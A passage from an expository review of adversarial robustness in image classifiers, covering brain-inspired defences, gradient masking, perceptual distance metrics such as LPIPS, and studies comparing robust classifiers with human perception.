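|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| With V1 front end | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
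| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |

The V1 front end did almost as well as adversarial training and reduced clean accuracy less. But these attacks are far weaker than the ones the adversarially trained network had learned to resist, so the comparison makes the front end look more robust than it is.

Removing the noise eliminated 30.6 of the 34.7 points gained in accuracy under attack. Yet the version without noise predicted the responses of V1 neurons about equally well, so a close match to V1 is not enough to make a network robust. Noise alone is not enough either. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50, they got less than half of the improvement, averaged over attacks and ordinary distortions. Removing the filters for high frequencies, which carry fine detail, lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points but helped against ordinary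 distortions.

Dapello and colleagues allowed for the noise by averaging ten gradients at each step of the attack, and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. When they switched the noise off after training, for both the attack and the test, more than half of the gain remained. This indicates that training with noise changed what the later layers learned, rather than only confusing the attacker.

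Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, are more sceptical. They tried to test seven VOneNets with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which does not use the gradient. AutoAttack failed to run on any of them, which they attribute to altered or masked gradients, and they suggest that earlier tests had overestimated the networks' robustness. This failure does not prove that a working attack would succeed, but it leaves the 51.1% figure unconfirmed by the test that most researchers now rely on.

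The main part of their study covers 118 other networks and 106 tests from Brain-Score, which compares networks with brain recordings and human behaviour and also includes engineering tasks. They ran AutoAttack with budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 grey level. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only at the smallest budget. At the two larger budgets, scores on many behavioural tests were negatively correlated with robustness.

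A few individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially those that measure whether a network sorts objects by shape or texture. Hoak and colleagues hope that designers can use this link to build more secure networks. But adversarial training itself increases shape bias, so robustness may lead to shape bias rather than result from it. If so, training a network to prefer shape might do little for its robustness.

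It is also unclear how human-like a V1 front end makes a network. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, researchers added a V1 front end to a small classifier trained on blurred photographs. They expected it to help the network recognise filtered images and overall shapes, but the results hardly changed. A later design, in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), adds the stages of vision that come before the cortex. It is designed for ordinary distortions, and for small images its V1 model omits the noise that had provided most of the protection against attacks.

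### The retina and its fixation points

Other designs imitate the eye. The retina's light-sensing cells are packed most densely at the centre of gaze, so people see only a small part of a scene sharply and move their eyes to see the rest. Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues imitated this in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* by sampling each picture densely around a fixation point and sparsely elsewhere. Their classifier did this for five fixation points, in the middle and towards the corners, and averaged the results. A second design took crops of four sizes around each point, shrank them all to 40 by 40 pixels and gave each size its own branch of the network.

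Both designs helped against small perturbations, raising accuracy by between 0% and about 30% for budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), depending on the attack and the images. They made no real difference at larger budgets, and on CIFAR-10 they were less robust than an adversarially trained network. The first design did not reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet it scored 62.9%, compared with 59.5% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

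These gains are modest but probably real. Many-step attacks did at least as much damage as single-step ones, attacks with the true gradient beat attacks without it, and running PGD for up to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only slightly further. Vuyyuru and colleagues also showed that the uneven sampling mattered. When they instead sampled the picture evenly at a lower resolution and enlarged it, the network was less robust than their best ordinary one.

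Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, obtained much higher figures by simulating another feature of the retina. Neighbouring light-sensing cells exchange current through channels called gap junctions, which smooths out noise. Their filter simulates one cell per pixel for 300 milliseconds and passes each cell's peak voltage to an ordinary classifier. On greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, a ResNet-50 with this filter kept 47.5% accuracy under PGD, while networks with JPEG kept about 10%. Adding random black and white specks to the training pictures raised the filtered network's accuracy to 83.1%.

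The same network kept only 75.7% under FGSM. This single-step attack did more damage than attacks with many steps, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Yue and colleagues themselves found the cause, which was that the attacker's gradient had not passed through the filter in the main tests. When they rewrote the filter as a differentiable network and let the gradient through, the attacks succeeded and the benefit disappeared. They reply that the brain has no pathway from the cortex back to the retina, and that human vision probably exploits this. That may be relevant to how brains learn, but an attacker who has a copy of the filter can compute its gradient without any such pathway.

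### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the boldest claim, in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They point out that a person's brain receives a stream of slightly different images rather than one frozen picture, because the eyes make tiny involuntary jumps and an object's sharpness and colour change with its distance from the centre of gaze. Their classifier imitates this by making copies of each picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise to the copies, shifts them slightly, makes small changes to their contrast and colour, enlarges them to the same size and classifies the whole stack at once.

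A second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that a perturbation which changes the final answer from "dog" to "car" often leaves the middle layers' features mostly dog-like. They therefore combine predictions from several layers, using a method called CrossMax. It first adjusts the scores so that no layer or category can dominate. It then uses, for example, the third-highest score for each category instead of the average, so an attacker gains little by thoroughly fooling one layer.

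Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 categories. These results were close to the best on record or better, without adversarial training. The perturbations also looked meaningful. An attack towards "cat" produced cat-like features, whereas an attack on an ordinary network produces something like static. They hypothesised that, in general, a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

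In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked it more carefully. In the table, each row below "PGD, 500 steps" adds to the attack in the row above it. All figures are for 100 test pictures and a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
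| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbation computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, different loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation, then applying that perturbation to the real defence. The voting rule had mainly been hiding the gradient. Much of the rest of the drop came from countering the random shifts and noise, which Zhang and colleagues did by averaging up to 100 gradients per step, ten times as many as in the tests of VOneNets. Their first version had an error that let perturbations exceed the budget. Stanislav Fort found it, and the table gives the corrected figures.

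The defence's gradients remained meaningful to people even though it lost most of its robustness, which is strong evidence against the proposed hypothesis. Robust networks often have gradients that people can interpret, but a network can have such gradients without being robust. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier defence, ME-Net, with the same combination.

### Training a network to match the brain

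All of these designs depend on a researcher's guess about which part of human vision matters. Neural guidance avoids the guess by training a network to reproduce brain activity. Early versions used recordings from V1. According to *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, training with recordings from mice made networks more robust, and recordings from macaques helped against ordinary distortions. The more recent *Monkey upload* argues that V1 is a poor guide because it responds to the slightest changes in an image, and instead matches a network to several stages of the macaque visual system.

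In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024), Shao, Ma and colleagues used brain scans of people looking at photographs. The main results come from one person, who had seen 9,841 different pictures in the scanner. That is too few to train a classifier, so they first trained seven networks to predict the response of seven visual areas, from V1 to areas much later in the brain's processing. These networks could then predict the brain's response to any photograph.

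Next they trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs into 50 ImageNet categories, with a second output that had to match the predicted response of one area:

loss = classification loss + α · ‖n(x) − b(x)‖²

Here b(x) is the predicted brain response to picture x, n(x) is the network's second output, and α sets how much the match counts. Both outputs share all the earlier layers, so the brain data influence the features the classifier uses.

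All seven guided networks kept a larger share of their clean accuracy under PGD than the unguided ones did. The benefit was smallest for V1 and V2, larger for V4, and largest for area TO, which is best known for responding to motion. The order was the same under FGSM, AutoAttack and two other attacks, and with scans from three other people. Guided networks were also less vulnerable than the controls to perturbations computed on an ordinary network. Gradient masking cannot explain this result, because the attack never used the guided network's gradient.

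The controls make this some of the best evidence for the first claim. In two of them, the network had to match the brain responses predicted for the wrong pictures. These networks were no more robust than the unguided one, so the benefit comes from information about how the brain responds to each picture, not from the extra training task or from noise. The ranking of the brain areas is less certain. TO may have come first partly because its data were better, with the cleanest scanner signal and the most accurate predictions.

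### Does the human frequency band explain the benefit?

Guidance changes a network in many ways, so we can't tell from its success which change makes the network more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested two possible explanations. The first, suggested by several earlier studies, is that guided networks rely more on low spatial frequencies. The second is that they rely more on the band of middle frequencies that people mainly use to recognise objects. Subramanian and colleagues located this band, called the recognition channel, at 28 to 56 cycles per image. Blurring, the usual way to make a network favour low frequencies, leaves part of the band intact, so earlier experiments could not separate the two explanations.

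To measure how much each network relied on different frequencies, Shao and colleagues attacked seven guided networks and three controls with PGD at 4/255 and calculated how the power of the successful perturbations was divided among the frequencies. They reasoned that an attacker with a limited budget will concentrate the perturbation at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. They compared each network with an unguided one. For robustness, they combined the accuracies under PGD at seven budgets, from 1/255 to 7/255. The table lists the frequency bands where reliance and robustness were clearly related.

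| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation between the band's share and robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

With ten networks, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that sorting them by robustness and by reliance on the human band gives almost the same order, with two pairs of neighbours swapped. Results were similar with other budgets and with FGSM.

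This evidence alone might suggest pushing classifiers towards the human band, which Shao and colleagues tried. Each frequency component of a picture has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bars fall. Edges and shapes appear where the phases of many components line up. Randomising the phases outside a chosen band leaves the contrast at every frequency unchanged, but only the chosen band still shows the object. Shao and colleagues altered 30% or 50% of the training pictures in this way, trained new ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch and tested them on normal pictures.

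| Frequencies that still showed the object | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human band only | Lower, and lower still with more altered pictures |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image only | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, chosen as a blur filter would | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human band in some pictures, below 3.5 in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human band | Lower |
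| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 | Lower, by a larger amount |

The training made the networks rely more on the bands that Shao and colleagues had targeted. Greater reliance on the human band made them less robust. Training on low frequencies helped a little, but those networks had shifted towards low frequencies much further than the guided networks had, and gained much less robustness. If this shift were the main cause of the guided networks' robustness, a larger shift should have brought at least as large a gain.

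The simplest explanation for the misleading correlation of 0.98 is a common cause. Guidance from a later brain area makes a network more robust and also moves its sensitivity towards the human band, so robustness and sensitivity in that band rise together across the ten networks even if neither affects the other. The way of measuring reliance may strengthen the pattern. The shares of all bands add up to 100%, so when a network becomes less sensitive to the finest detail, the other bands' combined share has to rise. These shares also show where a network is easiest to attack, whereas Subramanian and colleagues' noise test shows which frequencies it needs to recognise objects.

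The human band may still matter, since removing its structure in the steering experiments did lower robustness, though less than removing the lowest frequencies did. The experiments also used training pictures with scrambled phases, which are very unnatural and shift the whole network's frequency preference in one direction, whereas neurons in any one visual area prefer many different frequencies. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that building the preference into the network's structure might work better. Researchers have made a network more robust by putting a fixed blurring layer in front of it, but this also changes the gradient that the attacker uses.

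The paper gives the centre of the filter for the human band as 4.5 octaves, probably counted from 1.75 cycles per image, the lowest frequency in Subramanian and colleagues' test. This centres the filter at about 40 cycles, which is the centre of the band. The printed formula implies counting from 1 cycle per image, which would centre the filter at about 23 cycles, outside the band. That reading is less likely because the trained networks did rely more on the intended band.

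Shao and colleagues suspect that the real cause is how a guided network arranges pictures in its internal space. They had earlier found that guidance gathers the pictures of each category into tighter groups that are easier to separate, and that imposing only the rough layout of the brain's responses already gives some of the benefit. Results from the steered networks fit this idea. With one small exception for low frequencies, their arrangement of 1,000 photographs was no closer to the brain's than an ordinary network's, so learning which frequencies to use had not taught them which patterns to use within those frequencies. But this evidence too is so far mostly a correlation, and the idea needs the same kind of test.

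### Do robust classifiers see more like people?

Evidence from both neurons and behaviour supports the second claim. In the 2020 study, Dapello and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks predicted V1 neurons better than any of the other trained networks, and about as well as the front end they had built from V1 measurements. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* also found that adversarial training improved predictions of neurons in V1 and V4, a later area.

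*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reaches a different answer by comparing networks and brains only on information that matters for classifying the picture. By this measure, nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks were no more similar to macaque V4 and inferior temporal cortex than ordinary networks were, even though adversarial training had made them much less similar to ordinary networks. A network's features can therefore be useful for predicting neurons' responses even if the network does not use those features as the brain does.

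Model metamers test the similarity with people's own eyes. In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical. A model metamer of a picture x is another picture x′ that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network:

φ(x′) ≈ φ(x)

where φ is the activity of that layer. A program can start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the two match. To the network, as far as that layer is concerned, x and x′ are the same picture. If the network ignores the same differences as people do, a person should recognise the object in x′ too.

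Feather, Leclerc and colleagues ran this test in 2023. Metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks often looked like meaningless texture to people, while adversarial training made them easier to recognise. This agrees with the finding that perturbations from adversarially trained networks shift human choices much more than those from ordinary ones. But Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did too. The metamers that people failed to recognise therefore mostly reflected quirks of a single network.

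Other measurements go against the claim. Adversarial training widens the recognition channel beyond the human one and makes networks more vulnerable to many ordinary distortions. Whether it brings networks closer to people therefore seems to depend on the test.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

A robust network's metamers and perturbations can work on people even if the network shares only part of human vision. Reznik and colleagues therefore looked for controversial stimuli, which are images that two robust classifiers confidently label differently. At most one classifier can agree with people on each image, so these images are a quick test of whether a classifier draws its category boundaries where people do.

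The study used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives their robust accuracy against AutoAttack at the same budget. The last column shows how often each classifier matched an individual person's choice on the images made to target that classifier.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
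|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

Even the best of these classifiers mislabels more than a third of photographs under attacks small enough that they hardly affect people.

To make an image, Reznik and colleagues chose two classifiers and two categories, A and B. They then searched for a picture x that minimised

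−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign. The sum is small only if the first classifier is confident of A and the second is confident of B. The search did not adjust pixels directly, because earlier attempts to do so with pairs of robust classifiers had often produced images that people could not recognise. It adjusted the input of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. It also needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere.

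This produced 1,008 images, using six pairs of classifiers, eight categories such as lion, race car and container ship, and three images per combination. Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, with no time limit. For each image, they chose between the two categories and said how certain they were. Every image received ten judgments.

The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The majority answer of the other nine people matched each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so ambiguity in the images can't alone explain the classifiers' results. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them about 50% of the time.

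Part of this result follows from how the images were selected. On every image, one classifier favours A and the other favours B, and people could choose only A or B. Each human answer therefore matches exactly one of the two, so the four classifiers' average has to be 50%, however human-like they are. A single classifier could still have scored much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four came near this with real people, who sided with each classifier in a pair between 42% and 58% of the time. People therefore favoured none of the four, but this does not show that robust classifiers generally agree with people no better than chance.

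A fairer test uses classifiers that played no part in making the images. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more from the top of the February 2025 RobustBench ranking. On average, these matched an individual person's choices 67.3% of the time, and the best reached 73.2%. Two people matched each other 81.3% of the time on the same images. Robust classifiers therefore often make the same choices as a typical person, but considerably less often than another person does.

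Even the 14-point gap may not apply to ordinary photographs. Other robust classifiers, though not these 17, influenced which images were selected, and classifiers with similar training may find the same images difficult. The 17 agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. Nobody searched for images on which people disagree, so the test is harder for the machines than for the people. This matters little to whether robustness guarantees human-like categories, because a guarantee would have to hold on difficult images too.

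Across the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement with people and accuracy under PGD. There is little reason to expect one, because adversarial training controls the classifier's answers only within four grey levels of each training photograph. That is a small fraction of the distance between two unrelated photographs, so the training barely constrains where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" falls in the space between them.

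## What should count as a small change to an image?

Adversarial training protects a classifier only against the changes its designers allow during training. Ideally, they would allow every change that leaves the picture's content intact and no others. In practice, they nearly always limit how far the pixel values may move. This limit allows some changes that people see at once and excludes others that nobody notices.

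### Two norms

A norm turns a perturbation δ into a single number for its size. The two that researchers mostly use are the pixel distances described earlier:

maximum change: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

Euclidean size: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The perturbation budget ε limits the first norm. Neither norm depends on where the changes are, so shuffling them among the pixels leaves both norms the same, even though it can turn the outline of an animal into static.

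In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make two separate changes to an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, each of Euclidean size 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple. The other adds random noise, and the picture still shows a goldfinch. At 224 by 224 pixels, a size of 19 is a typical change of only about 12 grey levels per colour value.

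By contrast, moving a whole photograph one pixel to the left can produce a large Euclidean distance, though someone comparing the two versions side by side would be unlikely to spot a difference. Suppose the photograph shows grass, and neighbouring values typically differ by 30 grey levels. The shift then typically changes each value by 30 levels, giving a Euclidean size of 388 × 30/255 ≈ 46. That is one and a half times the size of the perturbations that made people choose a wrong category in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. Where a white fence post meets a dark hedge, single values can change by 200 levels, fifty times a budget of 4/255. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) point out in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* that Euclidean distance also differs from human judgements of blur.

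The norms also ignore contrast masking, in which texture hides faint patterns. Stripes that change pixel values by 4 levels count as equally large on a clear sky, where they may be visible, and on grass, which hides them.

### Why researchers still use pixel budgets

A pixel budget is exact, and PGD can enforce it with one simple correction after each step.

A fixed budget also makes results comparable. RobustBench tests all its CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. An adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.0%, and the best one from 2024 scores 73.7%. If every research group had used its own definition of an invisible change, nobody could tell how much of that difference was progress.

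Pixel budgets also make it possible to prove that a classifier's answer won't change. A budget gives every pixel value a range, and a program can work out, layer by layer, the range of activity that any allowed picture could produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct category is still above the highest possible score for every other, no allowed perturbation can change the answer, even one from an attack not yet invented. RobustBench lists a small network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures. This provable robustness comes with a large loss of ordinary accuracy, though, as the network labels only 44.73% of unattacked pictures correctly.

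RobustBench gives other reasons for studying norms, including that training against one kind of perturbation can help against others. How much it helps depends on the norm and the other attack.

### LPIPS and perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the pixel limit with a limit on LPIPS, a distance that Richard Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2018. To compute it, a program feeds both pictures to a trained network and records the activity of several layers. At each position in a layer there is a list of numbers, one for each kind of pattern that the network detects there. The program scales every list to length 1 and divides it by √(w · h), where w and h are the layer's width and height, so that large layers do not dominate. It then joins everything into one long list, φ(x). The distance between two pictures is the Euclidean distance between their lists:

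d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The 2018 version also weights the numbers to fit human judgments of similarity, but Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out.

This should handle both the shifted photograph and the stripes better. Later layers respond to patterns over a larger area, so moving the picture by one pixel changes their activity less. The network already responds strongly to grass, so after scaling, a few faint stripes probably make little difference.

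Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against human judgment by showing people a photograph and an attacked version of it for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and asking whether the two were the same. The test covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Even a network with random weights did better than Euclidean distance. However, the 0.94 is a correlation between averages for groups of pictures, so it is weaker evidence that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice a change to a single picture.

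Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with a limit on LPIPS in place of the pixel budget. It looks for the weights that minimise

the average over training images of [ max L(x′, y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

In one version, the classifier in training also computes the distance. In the other, a separate AlexNet does.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers on 100 ImageNet categories under five attacks. One attack limits the maximum change to any pixel value, and another limits the Euclidean size of the whole change. The other three alter the picture's JPEG coefficients, warp it slightly, or shift its colours. Laidlaw and colleagues set the strengths so that people notice each attack about equally often. The last column counts only pictures that a classifier gets right under all five.

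| Training | No attack | Maximum | Euclidean | JPEG | Warping | Colour | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, maximum change | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
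| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet it more than doubled the best score against all of them together. Nearly all of the gain was against warping and colour changes. Against the other three, perceptual training did about as well as adversarial training with a Euclidean limit.

The perceptually trained classifiers were not trained on the five attacks, but they were trained on similar ones. Nearly every picture vulnerable to the Euclidean or the warping attack was also vulnerable to an attack limited by LPIPS, the kind used in training. An attack that pastes a conspicuous sticker onto the picture can exceed the LPIPS limit, and the training gives no particular reason to expect protection against it.

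Nor did the training make classifiers robust to LPIPS-limited attacks themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack maximises

(best wrong score − correct score) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where the second term is a penalty for exceeding the limit. It cut the most robust classifier to 2.4% on the ImageNet categories and to 9.8% on CIFAR-10. The training had used a faster and cruder version of this attack, because the full version takes too long to run at every training step.

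### Attacking the distance

The network that computes LPIPS can be as vulnerable as any other. An attacker can look for a picture that people find very different from the original but that produces nearly the same activity in the network. The model metamers described earlier come close to this, but they only have to match the original in one layer. Keeping the LPIPS distance small is harder because LPIPS compares several layers, and activity in the early ones still reflects the pixels fairly closely.

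In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested a detector based on a related distance. The detector measured how far a picture's features lay from those of ordinary pictures and flagged anything too far away. It caught 100% of heavily altered CIFAR-10 images made by an attack that was not designed to evade it. When Borji changed the attack to minimise this distance as well, the detector caught none. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time, with changes to the pixels just as large. It also evaded a second detector fitted to different data, so the attacker did not need to know the detector's exact settings.

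Markus Kettunen and colleagues showed in 2019 that attacks can make LPIPS sharply contradict human judgment. Their remedy, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over many randomly transformed copies of the two pictures. Sara Ghazanfari and colleagues later created R-LPIPS by adversarially training the network that LPIPS uses. They also built LipSim, a distance computed with layers that cannot enlarge a change, so a small change to a picture has a provably limited effect on the measured distance. But R-LPIPS and LipSim both use a pixel norm to define the small changes they should resist, so they do not fully avoid the original problem.

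Tramèr and colleagues say a distance is aligned with people if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own category than to any picture of another. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because you could use it to label any new picture correctly. You would take one labelled example of each category and choose the label of the nearest one.

This is a much stricter demand than predicting what people will notice. Two photographs of cats can look nothing alike, and a measure of visibility should rate them as very different. The proof means that no simple formula can guarantee that a picture still shows the same thing, but it doesn't rule out a good measure of visibility.

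The alternative is to ask people. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for online studies in which people judge attacked images whose changes have no numerical limit. Asking people avoids choosing a norm, but it is slow, and participants' screen resolutions differ, which can affect whether they see a faint change.

### When the content changes and the answer does not

Besides reacting to changes people ignore, a classifier can fail to react to changes that alter what an image shows. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) describe this failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. On ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they could alter the part of almost any image that shows its category without changing the network's internal activity. They partly blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence for the right label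 but does little to make it respond to anything else in the image.

Training for robustness can make this worse. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to a picture x that makes people put it in another category. If the training budget, the largest change the classifier is trained to ignore, is above ε*(x), the classifier learns to give the old label to a picture that now shows something else. If the budget is smaller, the classifier may still be fooled by larger changes that leave the category the same. With a poor measure of size, no single budget avoids both problems. The goldfinch became a pineapple at a Euclidean size of 19, while a one-pixel shift of a grassy photograph can have a size of 46, so a classifier that ignored every change up to 46 would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

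Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only image collection on which classifiers had become robust to large changes. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for a similar-looking training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used that image to alter the original within a set limit. The researchers also made some images by hand. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a new digit.

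| Limit | Made by | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0% |
| Number of pixels changed | Program | 55% |
| Maximum change of 0.3 (about 77 grey levels) | Program | 21% |
| Maximum change of 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Maximum change of 0.4 (102 grey levels) | Program | 37% |
| Maximum change of 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

They then gave the images to a classifier with a proven robust accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones, where guessing would give about 10%. The proof guarantees that the classifier keeps its answer on most of these images, so when people change theirs, it is nearly always wrong. The proof is valid, but it is a mistake to assume that every picture within the budget still shows the same digit.

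A budget of 102 grey levels is far larger than the 4 or 8 levels usual for photographs, so this experiment can't show that the usual budgets are too large. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even classifiers trained with MNIST budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to such attacks than undefended ones. Jacobsen (2019) also reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training for robustness within a norm increased this vulnerability.

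Borji measured how much classifiers and people can disagree when the change to an image has a minimum size instead of a maximum. The attack moves an image at least a given Euclidean distance from the original while lowering the loss for the correct category, so that the classifier's answer stays the same. Five people then tried to recognise CIFAR-10 images altered this way and others with random noise of the same size, with the option to answer "cannot tell".

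| Euclidean size | Typical change in grey levels | Classifier, attacked pictures | People, attacked pictures | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 5 | 23 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 37 | 100% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 55 | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 74 | 100% | 8% | 5% |

This pilot had only 260 judgments, but the gap at the largest sizes is too wide to be explained by sampling error. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy also never changed its answer, so its resistance to small harmful changes did not protect it from this attack.

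In the MNIST failure, people saw a new digit, but here they mostly saw nothing they could name and chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the pictures at the largest size. The classifier had to assign each picture to one of ten fixed categories. It could still have done so with a low probability, but its confidence stayed close to 100%.

Random noise made the pictures about as hard for people as the attack did. But the attacked pictures still contained evidence that networks could use, including networks other than the one under attack. At size 16, a second network, VGG-11, labelled 48.5% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 14.5% of those with random noise.

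### The CIFAR-10 record and the highest possible score

As of April 2026, the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that achieved it, which was trained with about 300 million synthetic pictures. The network labels 93.68% of unattacked pictures correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

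Some publications give a higher record of 75.28%, from *MeanSparse* by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024). They added a step to Bartoldson and colleagues' network that replaces internal values close to their average with the average. They acknowledge that this step masks gradients, because its slope is zero around the average. But they argued that the improvement was mostly real, because it also appeared in black-box tests and their own adaptive attack reduced it only slightly. A stronger attack using BPDA has since lowered the figure to 73.10%, which is below the network's score without the step. The same happened with another network, which scores 71.07% without the step and 68.94% with it.

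Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether 100% accuracy was a sensible goal. Their network got 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 judged the attacked versions of these pictures, naming the category and saying whether they were confident. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original category, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid, meaning that they no longer showed what their label said.

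In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had added something that looked like another category. The rest showed no clear object. Changes within 8 grey levels can have these effects because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across and often already blurry. Another reason is that the attack followed the gradient of a robust network, and such gradients tend to produce changes that are meaningful to people.

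The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked pictures. If they would also have been right on all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, they would average 90.46% on the whole test. A classifier that gave the same answers as they did would therefore score almost ten points below 100%, even though it made no mistakes that they didn't make. Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

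The 90% figure is only a rough estimate. Three researchers who knew the purpose of the study are a small and unusual sample, and they probably wouldn't have been right on all of the other 7,371 pictures. Some of the difficulty also came from the photographs, since people got about one in nine wrong even without the attack. As in the earlier experiments on people, the perturbations were aimed at a network.

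Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar number by training many networks of different sizes on synthetic data of varying quantity and quality, then fitting formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect data. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available at the time. The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but the second is extrapolated a long way from networks that score 74% or less. A better training method could also change it.

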